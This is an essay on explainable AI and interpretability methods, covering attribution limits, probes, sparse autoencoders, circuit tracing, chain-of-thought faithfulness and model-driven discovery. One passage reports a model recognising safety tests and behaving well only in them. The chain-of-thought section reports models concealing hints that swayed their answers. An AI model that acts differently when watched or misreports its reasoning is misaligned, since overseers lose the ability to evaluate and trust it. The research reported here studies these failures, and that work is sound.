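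This result concerns deliberate deception and does not show that explanations of honestly built models hide bias in the same way. But it means a regulator should not accept a company's clean LIME or SHAP report as proof that its model is fair. The trick leaves most decisions about real people unchanged, so a regulator could still find the discrimination by comparing those decisions across groups. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistical analysis to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

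### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

Even when nobody is trying to deceive, an attribution may not contain the information people want from it. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a bank will approve a loan, using only the applicant's income:

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
| £29,000 | 29% | 31% |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 30% | 30% |
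| £31,000 | 31% | 29% |

Because credits have to add up to the difference from the baseline, income gets 20 percentage points of credit in both models. Earning slightly more would help an applicant only in Model 1, but an applicant who sees this credit might conclude that it would help in Model 2 as well.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method assigns features credits that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the credit it would get from its own function alone.

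The theorem also has conditions on the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, although the proof extends to features with enough separate values. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as the £20,000 income does. The set of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour of interest near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this last condition.

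Now suppose that a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising or falling with income. The user wants a rule that works for every model in the set. Whatever rule they choose,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here, sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed rate of recognising a falling output, and specificity is its guaranteed rate of recognising a rising one. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of falling outputs, its guaranteed rate for rising outputs is at most 10%. The user could do as well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "falling" 90% of the time.

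The theorem is about guarantees across all possible models, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks that people train in practice. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

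The theorem has exceptions. All these methods describe a linear model correctly, and a gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. For a larger change, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau's team consider a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would test whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, detecting such an effect over 90% of the time and never raising a false alarm. With one feature, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best when the user already suspects a particular few, such as the pixels of a hospital's tag.

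*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting each feature separately can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and recommends crediting groups of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If one pneumonia model relies on breathing rate and an equally good one relies on blood oxygen, a faithful ranking has to change when the hospital switches between them. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied.

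### Judging a method by its question

Defenders of post hoc explanation reply that these results show the need for clearer questions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) observes that attribution methods are all supposed to find the "important" features, yet their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. It asks developers to state which question a method answers. *GFGE* (2026) argues that the choice of method should depend on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of a mistake. Bilodeau's team also recommends defining the task first.

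| Method | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which parts of this input matter in a linear approximation of the model nearby | How the model behaves where the approximation fits badly |
| Shapley values | How to divide the difference between this output and a chosen reference | What would happen if one feature rose or fell |
| Gradient saliency map | Which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly | The effect of larger changes, and what the model recognises in those pixels |
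| Counterfactual explanation | Which change to these inputs would produce a different decision | Which other features matter, and whether a person could make that change alone |

This reply works only if people also state their assumptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative if it rules out some models that the prediction alone does not. Without assumptions about the model, common methods fail even this test, which the paper attributes to the task rather than to bad algorithms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists choices, such as the baseline, for researchers to report with every heatmap or ranking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post hoc attributions for language models can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because developers did not train the models to support them.

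An attribution is most useful as a suggestion that someone can test. Lapuschkin's team tested a heatmap from the horse photographs by removing the tag and seeing how the classifier's output changed.

### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop trying to earn users' trust with post hoc explanations. They reason that if an explanation matches a black box completely, the model is no longer a black box and needs no separate explanation. If the match is incomplete, they argue, people need to know where the explanation departs from the model, which requires another explanation with the same problem. The second half of this argument is too strong, because a user can run an approximation and the model on the same inputs, measure how far they differ, and decide that the approximation is close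 enough without explaining every difference.

Another main objection to these methods is that they explain the model, while users often want an explanation of the world. An attribution can highlight a feature that has no statistical connection with the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and another records only the same noise. A good model of the signal subtracts the second reading from the first, so it depends on the second sensor, even though that sensor's reading alone doesn't help predict the signal. A doctor or scientist who took the attribution as a list of likely causes would be misled.

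Afroogh and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong predictions. They propose that experts test and certify a system's outputs. They compare this to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors use because trials have shown it works, even though nobody fully understands how. They accept that explanation methods help developers find faults, so they disagree with the defenders mainly about what to offer users.

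Testing a model as rigorously as a drug would take more than a held-out test. A drug trial intervenes on the kind of patients who will take the drug, whereas a held-out test only checks a model on more data from the same source. The newsgroup classifier scored 94% on a held-out test, but LIME's explanations showed Ribeiro's team that it would probably fail a test on posts without headers.

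## Reading a neural network's internals and asking a model to explain itself

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work by running a model on altered inputs, so they reveal little about the steps between input and output. Researchers who have a copy of a neural network can also record its activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes an input. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from these numbers what the network computes. Asking a language model how it reached its answer seems easier.

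### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. The usual kind is linear, like the ones Liu's team used on their orbit models:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *h* values are the activations at one layer. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. (The inductive bias probe, despite its name, is a different kind of test.) As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 catalogued what probes could recover from language networks, such as grammatical categories and the length of a sentence.

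Probes can work very well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, Gemma 2 9B. The probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on requests from different sources, some disguised in ways that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat that text in capital letters.

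The activations therefore contained information about intent, but this does not show that the chatbot used it. Suppose two networks diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. Each has an internal value *c* for how cloudy the lungs look and another, *s*, which is 1 for X-rays from one hospital and 0 for those from another.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.8*c* | 0.5*c* + 0.3*s* |
| Accuracy of a probe for the hospital | 100% | 100% |
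| Effect on the output of changing *s* from 1 to 0 | None | Falls by 0.3 |

The probe is perfectly accurate in both cases, but only Network 2 uses the hospital in its diagnosis. In Pearl's terms, probing is a form of seeing, while changing *s* is a form of intervening.

A probe can also combine many activations into a quantity that the network never computes. Smith and colleagues accept that their probe may have captured a mixture of concepts rather than harmful intent alone. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real labels reflects the probe's ability to fit labels more than what the network represents.

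### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to look for. Inspecting single neurons doesn't solve this, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without labels. It approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum

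*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* is a direction and each *z* is how strongly that direction is active. Researchers call the directions features, though they are inside the network and are not inputs like age or income. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*zⱼ*|.

The first term is the approximation error. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, so that most features are zero for any given input.

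Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features: "horse" at (1, 0), "rider" at (0, 1) and "race" at (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activations (3, 4) exactly as either 3 × horse + 4 × rider or 5 × race. The sparsity penalty is 7*λ* for the first and 5*λ* for the second, so training favours "race". This shorter description is helpful if the network does represent races, but wrong if it represents horses and riders separately.

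Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for one layer of a small language model, 32 times the number of activations in that layer. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having another language model read them.

### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change activations while the network runs and see how the output changes. They can suppress a feature, strengthen it, or replace it with its value from another input. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the feature than a probe's accuracy is, because the input stays the same and any change in the output must come from the intervention.

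In an online discussion of Smith's results, one researcher reported that directions found by linear probes classified well but could not be used to steer a model. The researcher did get a direction that worked for both purposes by subtracting the average activations without a concept from the average activations with it.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a practical use of reading a model's internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers used a contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

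An intervention shows that the output depends on the altered activations, but not that the researcher has correctly identified what they represent. Subtracting a direction could also disturb something else, and Google DeepMind warns that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. A negative result is ambiguous too, because other parts of the network may compensate for the suppressed part.

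### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another as a network processes a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing*. They first built a replacement model by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of each layer using 30 million features in all. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the imitation differed from the original, and copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, removed those that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand.

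When the researchers gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could have identified the state first. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then tested the main route by altering features in Claude itself:

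| Change | Claude's output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The last result is the most persuasive because, if Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping one state for another should not have produced the new state's capital.

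Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Even then, a graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder applied to a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but hid the real path by turning a process with several steps into a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models. This kind of error would hide the step through Texas rather than invent it, so it casts more doubt on the direct route from Dallas to Austin than on the route through Texas.

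### Features in random networks

Adebayo's team tested saliency maps by scrambling a network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Another language model then described each feature and tried to judge from the description whether highlighted words in a text activated it.

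In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, though the gap was wider in the smallest model. When the researchers replaced every word with random noise, the scores fell almost to chance. Features from random networks probably score well because text already has a structure that an autoencoder can find. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, and even a random network responds to it consistently, so a feature for that word is easy to describe. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, whereas features in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.

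Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features by using artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. When all the directions were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered three of the 3,200.

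They then turned to real language models and compared normal autoencoders with versions whose features or activation patterns they had kept at, or close to, random starting values:

| Measure | Restricted versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the approximation | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
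| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores are therefore not enough to show that a set of features is meaningful. The last row also limits what an intervention can prove, because researchers could edit the model about as well with features that had barely moved from random directions. Trained features may still be meaningful, since one of the restricted versions let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn something from the data.

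### Results on practical tasks

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent. They expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar requests better than a linear probe, since it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. But a classifier with one feature could not even fit the training examples, and one with about 20 features did well on requests similar to those examples but noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give this research lower priority.

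Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe. Nothing guarantees that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the network's own concept might only partly match what people mean by harmful intent. An autoencoder that found the network's concept would then be worse at applying the human label but might be better at predicting when the chatbot would refuse. Google DeepMind's researchers replied that their view rested on several failures, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder was missing something important.

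Marks's objection is fair for this one test, but it doesn't explain why researchers had found so few tasks on which autoencoders beat simpler methods. Marks had proposed one such task, which was to remove a known shortcut from a classifier without labelled data that isolates the shortcut. The shortcut was gender in a task about people's biographies, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

Both sides agree that autoencoders can suggest things to investigate. In an early version of Smith's data, only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed this when they saw that a question-mark feature was among the best at separating harmless requests from the rest. They then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by another group that compared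 autoencoders with simpler methods, leaves open the possibility that future autoencoders will do better.

### Several explanations of one network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards pick out a single circuit and a single account of what it does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

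One difficulty is that the same neuron can fit different descriptions. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs:

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Counting values above 0.5 as "yes" | Counting values above 1.5 as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" with the lower threshold and "both inputs are 1" with the higher one. If the rest of the circuit makes sense under either description, the usual standards give no reason to choose one over the other.

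Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network carried them out. Using interventions to check each match, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This goes further than the Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data, because these competing explanations all describe one model with fixed weights.

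Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that all these networks are far smaller and simpler than a language model, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

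They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with two different sets of equations that make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Similarly, an account of a network could be good enough if people can use it to predict and control what the network does. But the account must also work on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method that guarantees some stability.

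### The field in late 2026

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had dropped its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts with a concrete problem, tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and judges an approach by whether it solves the problem. It still regards more ambitious work as one reasonable bet among several. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make graphs like Anthropic's for popular open models.

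Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the field has no agreed standards yet. They report calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims, and say it is unclear whether current methods can catch the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The evidence supports using these methods to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses on the original model, as with Dallas and Austin, but not treating a labelled feature or a circuit diagram as a full account of how a network works.

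### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Reasoning models are trained to do this at length. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it leaves out something that affected the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the text mentions the hint.

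*Thought Branches* (2025) described how hints can shift a model's answers even when its chain of thought never mentions them. The study regenerated the reasoning from different points and compared the resulting answers to find where a hint takes effect. This can distinguish a hint that affects how the model frames the question from one that affects how it weighs the evidence at the end. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models did.

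*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 12 open reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The kind of model and its training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints about consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time.

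These rates depend partly on how one decides whether a response counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 responses, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking of models is therefore more informative than any single percentage, though it may also depend on the method.

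Reasoning models produce two texts, the thinking and the final answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of these cases, neither text acknowledged the hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. When the hint was about consistency, the model acknowledged it in the thinking but not in the answer in 72.2% of cases. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The counts show that the two texts differ, but not that concealment caused the difference.

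In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted hints in the models' reasoning. For example, they inserted a sentence about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They reported that such insertions changed the models' outputs, but that the models did not disclose them.

### Why a self-explanation is different

A language model produces an explanation like any other text, by predicting what comes next. Because it has learned from many human explanations, it can produce a convincing one whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer. One reader's summary of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a maths example from Anthropic's research in which Claude settled on the final number first and then produced steps that led to it. Those steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation to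 a person checking them.

Probes and LIME's approximations are also predictive models and can be wrong, but researchers fit them to a network's activations or outputs and can measure how well they match. When a model explains its own answer through ordinary text prediction, nothing compares the explanation with the activations that produced the answer. The explanation may still be accurate, since the same network produces both, but its fluency is not evidence of that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's faithfulness as separate from how plausible it seems and how much it helps people.

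Reasoning that a model writes before its answer becomes part of the model's input, so it can help cause the answer. This is why the planted sentence about Einstein had an effect. A chain of thought can still leave out other causes, so reading it can help people spot a problem but can't show that there is none.

People can also test a model's stated reason without examining its internals. If a chatbot says it rated a job application low because of an employment gap, they can remove the gap and ask for a new rating. If the rating stays low, the gap was not enough to explain it.

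## Studies in which people learned something new from a model

Researchers usually examine a network to find out whether they can rely on it. A few have instead used a network to look for new facts about chess, courts or disease. They have to extract a pattern from the network in a form people can use, and then reduce link uncertainty by finding evidence outside the model that the pattern matters in the world.

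### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It plays better than any person, so it may use ideas that people have not discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

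AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search ends with one chosen line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers recorded the network's activations along these lines and looked for weights that would turn the activations at each position into a score. This is how a linear probe works, but they used the program's choices in place of human labels. The chosen line had to score higher than the rejected lines at every step, or lower at every step if the plan was to avoid something. Of the weights that met this condition, the researchers took those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. If one activation is 3 in the chosen line and 1 in a rejected line, and another is 2 in both, only the first needs a nonzero weight.

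Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected positions that illustrated the concept and chose as the student a version that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

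A last filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were not novel enough. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in the network's activations, using AlphaZero's own games and then grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always closer. Passing this test shows that a concept is less typical of human play, but people may still have thought of it, since players may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

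### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
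|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The fourth player's one-puzzle improvement could easily be chance.

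The study also had no control group. Some puzzles may have been harder than others, although the researchers divided them between the two tests at random. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players may also simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with elite players, who already look for ideas that are not obvious. They call the study a proof of concept.

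Their experiment on the student program did include a control, in which they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The program improved much less than when they trained it on a concept's positions. But training on a concept also made it better at random positions, so some of what it learned was general. A comparable test for people would show other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and check whether they improved as much.

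The players never received a name or description for any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The solution to another puzzle for the same concept was a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

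The grandmaster who studied this concept went from none correct out of four to two, and could explain why the queen move was useful. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear even to them what this plan has in common with the others. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, which would fit a great deal of good chess. The players may therefore have learned to recognise a kind of position without learning a principle they could explain to someone else.

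Such concepts may be hard to name because strong programs represent chess differently from people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Schut's team took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero.

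Because the rules of chess are completely known, players can test an unfamiliar idea, even one they can't name, by playing it out against a strong program to see whether it works. People who find a pattern in human behaviour have no comparable way to test it.

### A pattern in judges' decisions

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) looked for other influences on the decision in 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Judges there jailed about 23% of defendants.

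The researchers trained one model on each defendant's age, gender, current charge and criminal record, and a neural network on the pixels of the defendant's mugshot. Both predicted the judge's decision, not the defendant's behaviour. Together they reached an AUC of 0.780, while the mugshot network alone reached 0.625. Since guessing scores 0.5, the mugshot's share of the predictable signal was

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%.

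Measured by R² instead, the share was about 27% (0.03 / 0.11). These are shares of the little that the models could predict. The R² of 0.03 means the mugshots accounted for only about 3% of all the variation in judges' decisions.

Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail, based on their mugshots, at a rate 20.4 percentage points higher than the quarter with the lowest. The network's predictions partly reflected known influences. Gender, age, race, skin tone and ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness, along with people's guesses about who would be jailed, explained about 22% of the variation in the predictions. But the predictions were nearly as strongly related to judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for all of these. The people guessing saw pairs of real mugshots and picked the jailed defendant only 51.4% of the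 time.

Judges might reasonably consider a defendant's face if it revealed something about risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that, if judges used faces only for this reason, the link between the network's predictions and later arrests would have to be nearly twice as strong as it was in their data. They tentatively conclude that the pattern reflects errors by judges. However, they could measure new arrests only among released defendants, and arrests also depend on the police, who may react to faces too.

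### Putting the pattern into words

The researchers knew that something in the face predicted jailing, but did not yet know what it was. Saliency maps were little help. When they tried one on a network that estimated age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a map that picked out the mouth would not have shown how the mouth had to change to alter the prediction.

They instead made pairs of artificial faces that differed in their predicted chance of jail. They first trained a generator, a network that produces new mugshots, against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. They then changed a generated face in small steps that raised or lowered the prediction, using the generator to keep the face realistic. In one example, the predicted chance ranged from 13% to 41%. Changing pixels without the generator would also have raised the prediction, but the result would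 no longer have looked like a face.

To avoid projecting their own ideas onto the pairs, Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people interpret them. The researchers first checked the procedure on faces altered to look older or younger. Participants who did not know what differed learned to pick the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Next, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of defendants who differed in predicted risk. They guessed which defendant was more likely to go to jail, learned the right answer after each pair, and earned money for correct guesses. Their accuracy began close to chance but reached 67% after 30 pairs. The researchers then asked them to describe the difference. Three assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the descriptions into categories, and nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the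 defendant was.

The researchers tested whether this name described anything in the network's predictions for real people by having 343 other people rate 32,881 actual mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted chances of jail. But grooming alone explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the predictions, and grooming combined with all the known influences left about three-quarters unexplained.

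To look for another feature, the researchers then matched jailed and released defendants who had similar grooming and skin tone, trained a new network on these cases, and generated new pairs of faces. The most noticeable difference described by a new group of 52 people was a wider, rounder or puffier face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced more often, even after the researchers controlled for demographic features and known psychological ones.

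| Groups compared | Difference in jailing rate |
|---|---|
| Arrested for a violent or a nonviolent crime | 4.8 percentage points |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 percentage points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7 percentage points |

Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern. The researchers also set aside 19,009 cases and did not examine them until the journal had accepted their paper. The main findings held up in those cases too.

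### Why the result is a hypothesis

The study shows that judges jail badly groomed defendants more often, but not that they would jail fewer people if more defendants were better groomed. In Pearl's terms, the researchers observed defendants' grooming but did not intervene to change it. Judges also hear information the models didn't have, such as the police account of the arrest. Someone arrested after a fight may look dishevelled in the mugshot, and the judge may be reacting to the fight.

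Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing causation is beyond the scope of their study, but they offer some evidence that appearance influences who is jailed. Grooming and heaviness did not seem to be proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In a separate experiment, participants imagined being the judge and saw criminal records with mugshots randomly altered to change how well-groomed or heavy-faced the defendant looked. They chose to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. Because the alterations were random, appearance must have influenced these decisions. However, the participants were not judges, and their decisions were hypothetical. A direct test would be to offer a random half of real defendants the chance to wash and shave before their hearing, then compare how many in each half are jailed.

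It is also uncertain whether the network itself relies on grooming. The pictures in each altered pair could differ in many ways, and participants named only the differences they noticed. The ratings of real mugshots show that grooming correlates with the network's predictions, but the network could be using something else that correlates with grooming. Altering only the grooming in a picture would be a better test.

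Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce a concept people don't already have, since someone has to name it. Schut's team avoided this limit by teaching with examples instead of words. But people need a name for a finding to apply it elsewhere. Once researchers suspect that skin colour affects jailing, for example, they can ask whether it also affects police stops, and whether the effect is weaker at night, when officers can't see it as easily. A grandmaster who has only learned to recognise certain positions can't ask such questions.

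### Findings tested on new patients and in the laboratory

In the mugshot study and more widely, a model finds a regularity, people name it, and separate evidence has to show whether it is causal. Research can stall before anyone names the regularity. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a network that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could, which suggests that some physical causes of pain are visible in X-rays but unknown to medicine. The researchers could not isolate those causes.

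In January 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined the internals of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood, and found that it relied mainly on the fragments' lengths. They used this finding to build a simple, readable classifier, which generalised better to an independent group of patients than previously reported kinds of marker. This makes it less likely that the pattern was a quirk of the original data, but it does not show that fragment length has any role in causing the disease. A diagnostic test needs only a sign that reliably accompanies the disease, though someone looking for a treatment would need to know more.

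In September 2026, *JEPA-Anything* described how researchers analysed the separate factors their model had learned and used them to choose a combination of two interventions to test against liver cancer. One was IL-18, a protein that stimulates immune cells, and the other blocked CD73, an enzyme that helps tumours suppress the immune response. The researchers tested the combination on cancer cells grown with immune cells, on miniature tumours grown from patients' cells, on fragments of patients' tumours, and in mice with working immune systems. In the miniature tumours and the fragments, with three specimens of each, the combination killed more tumour cells than either intervention alone or no treatment.

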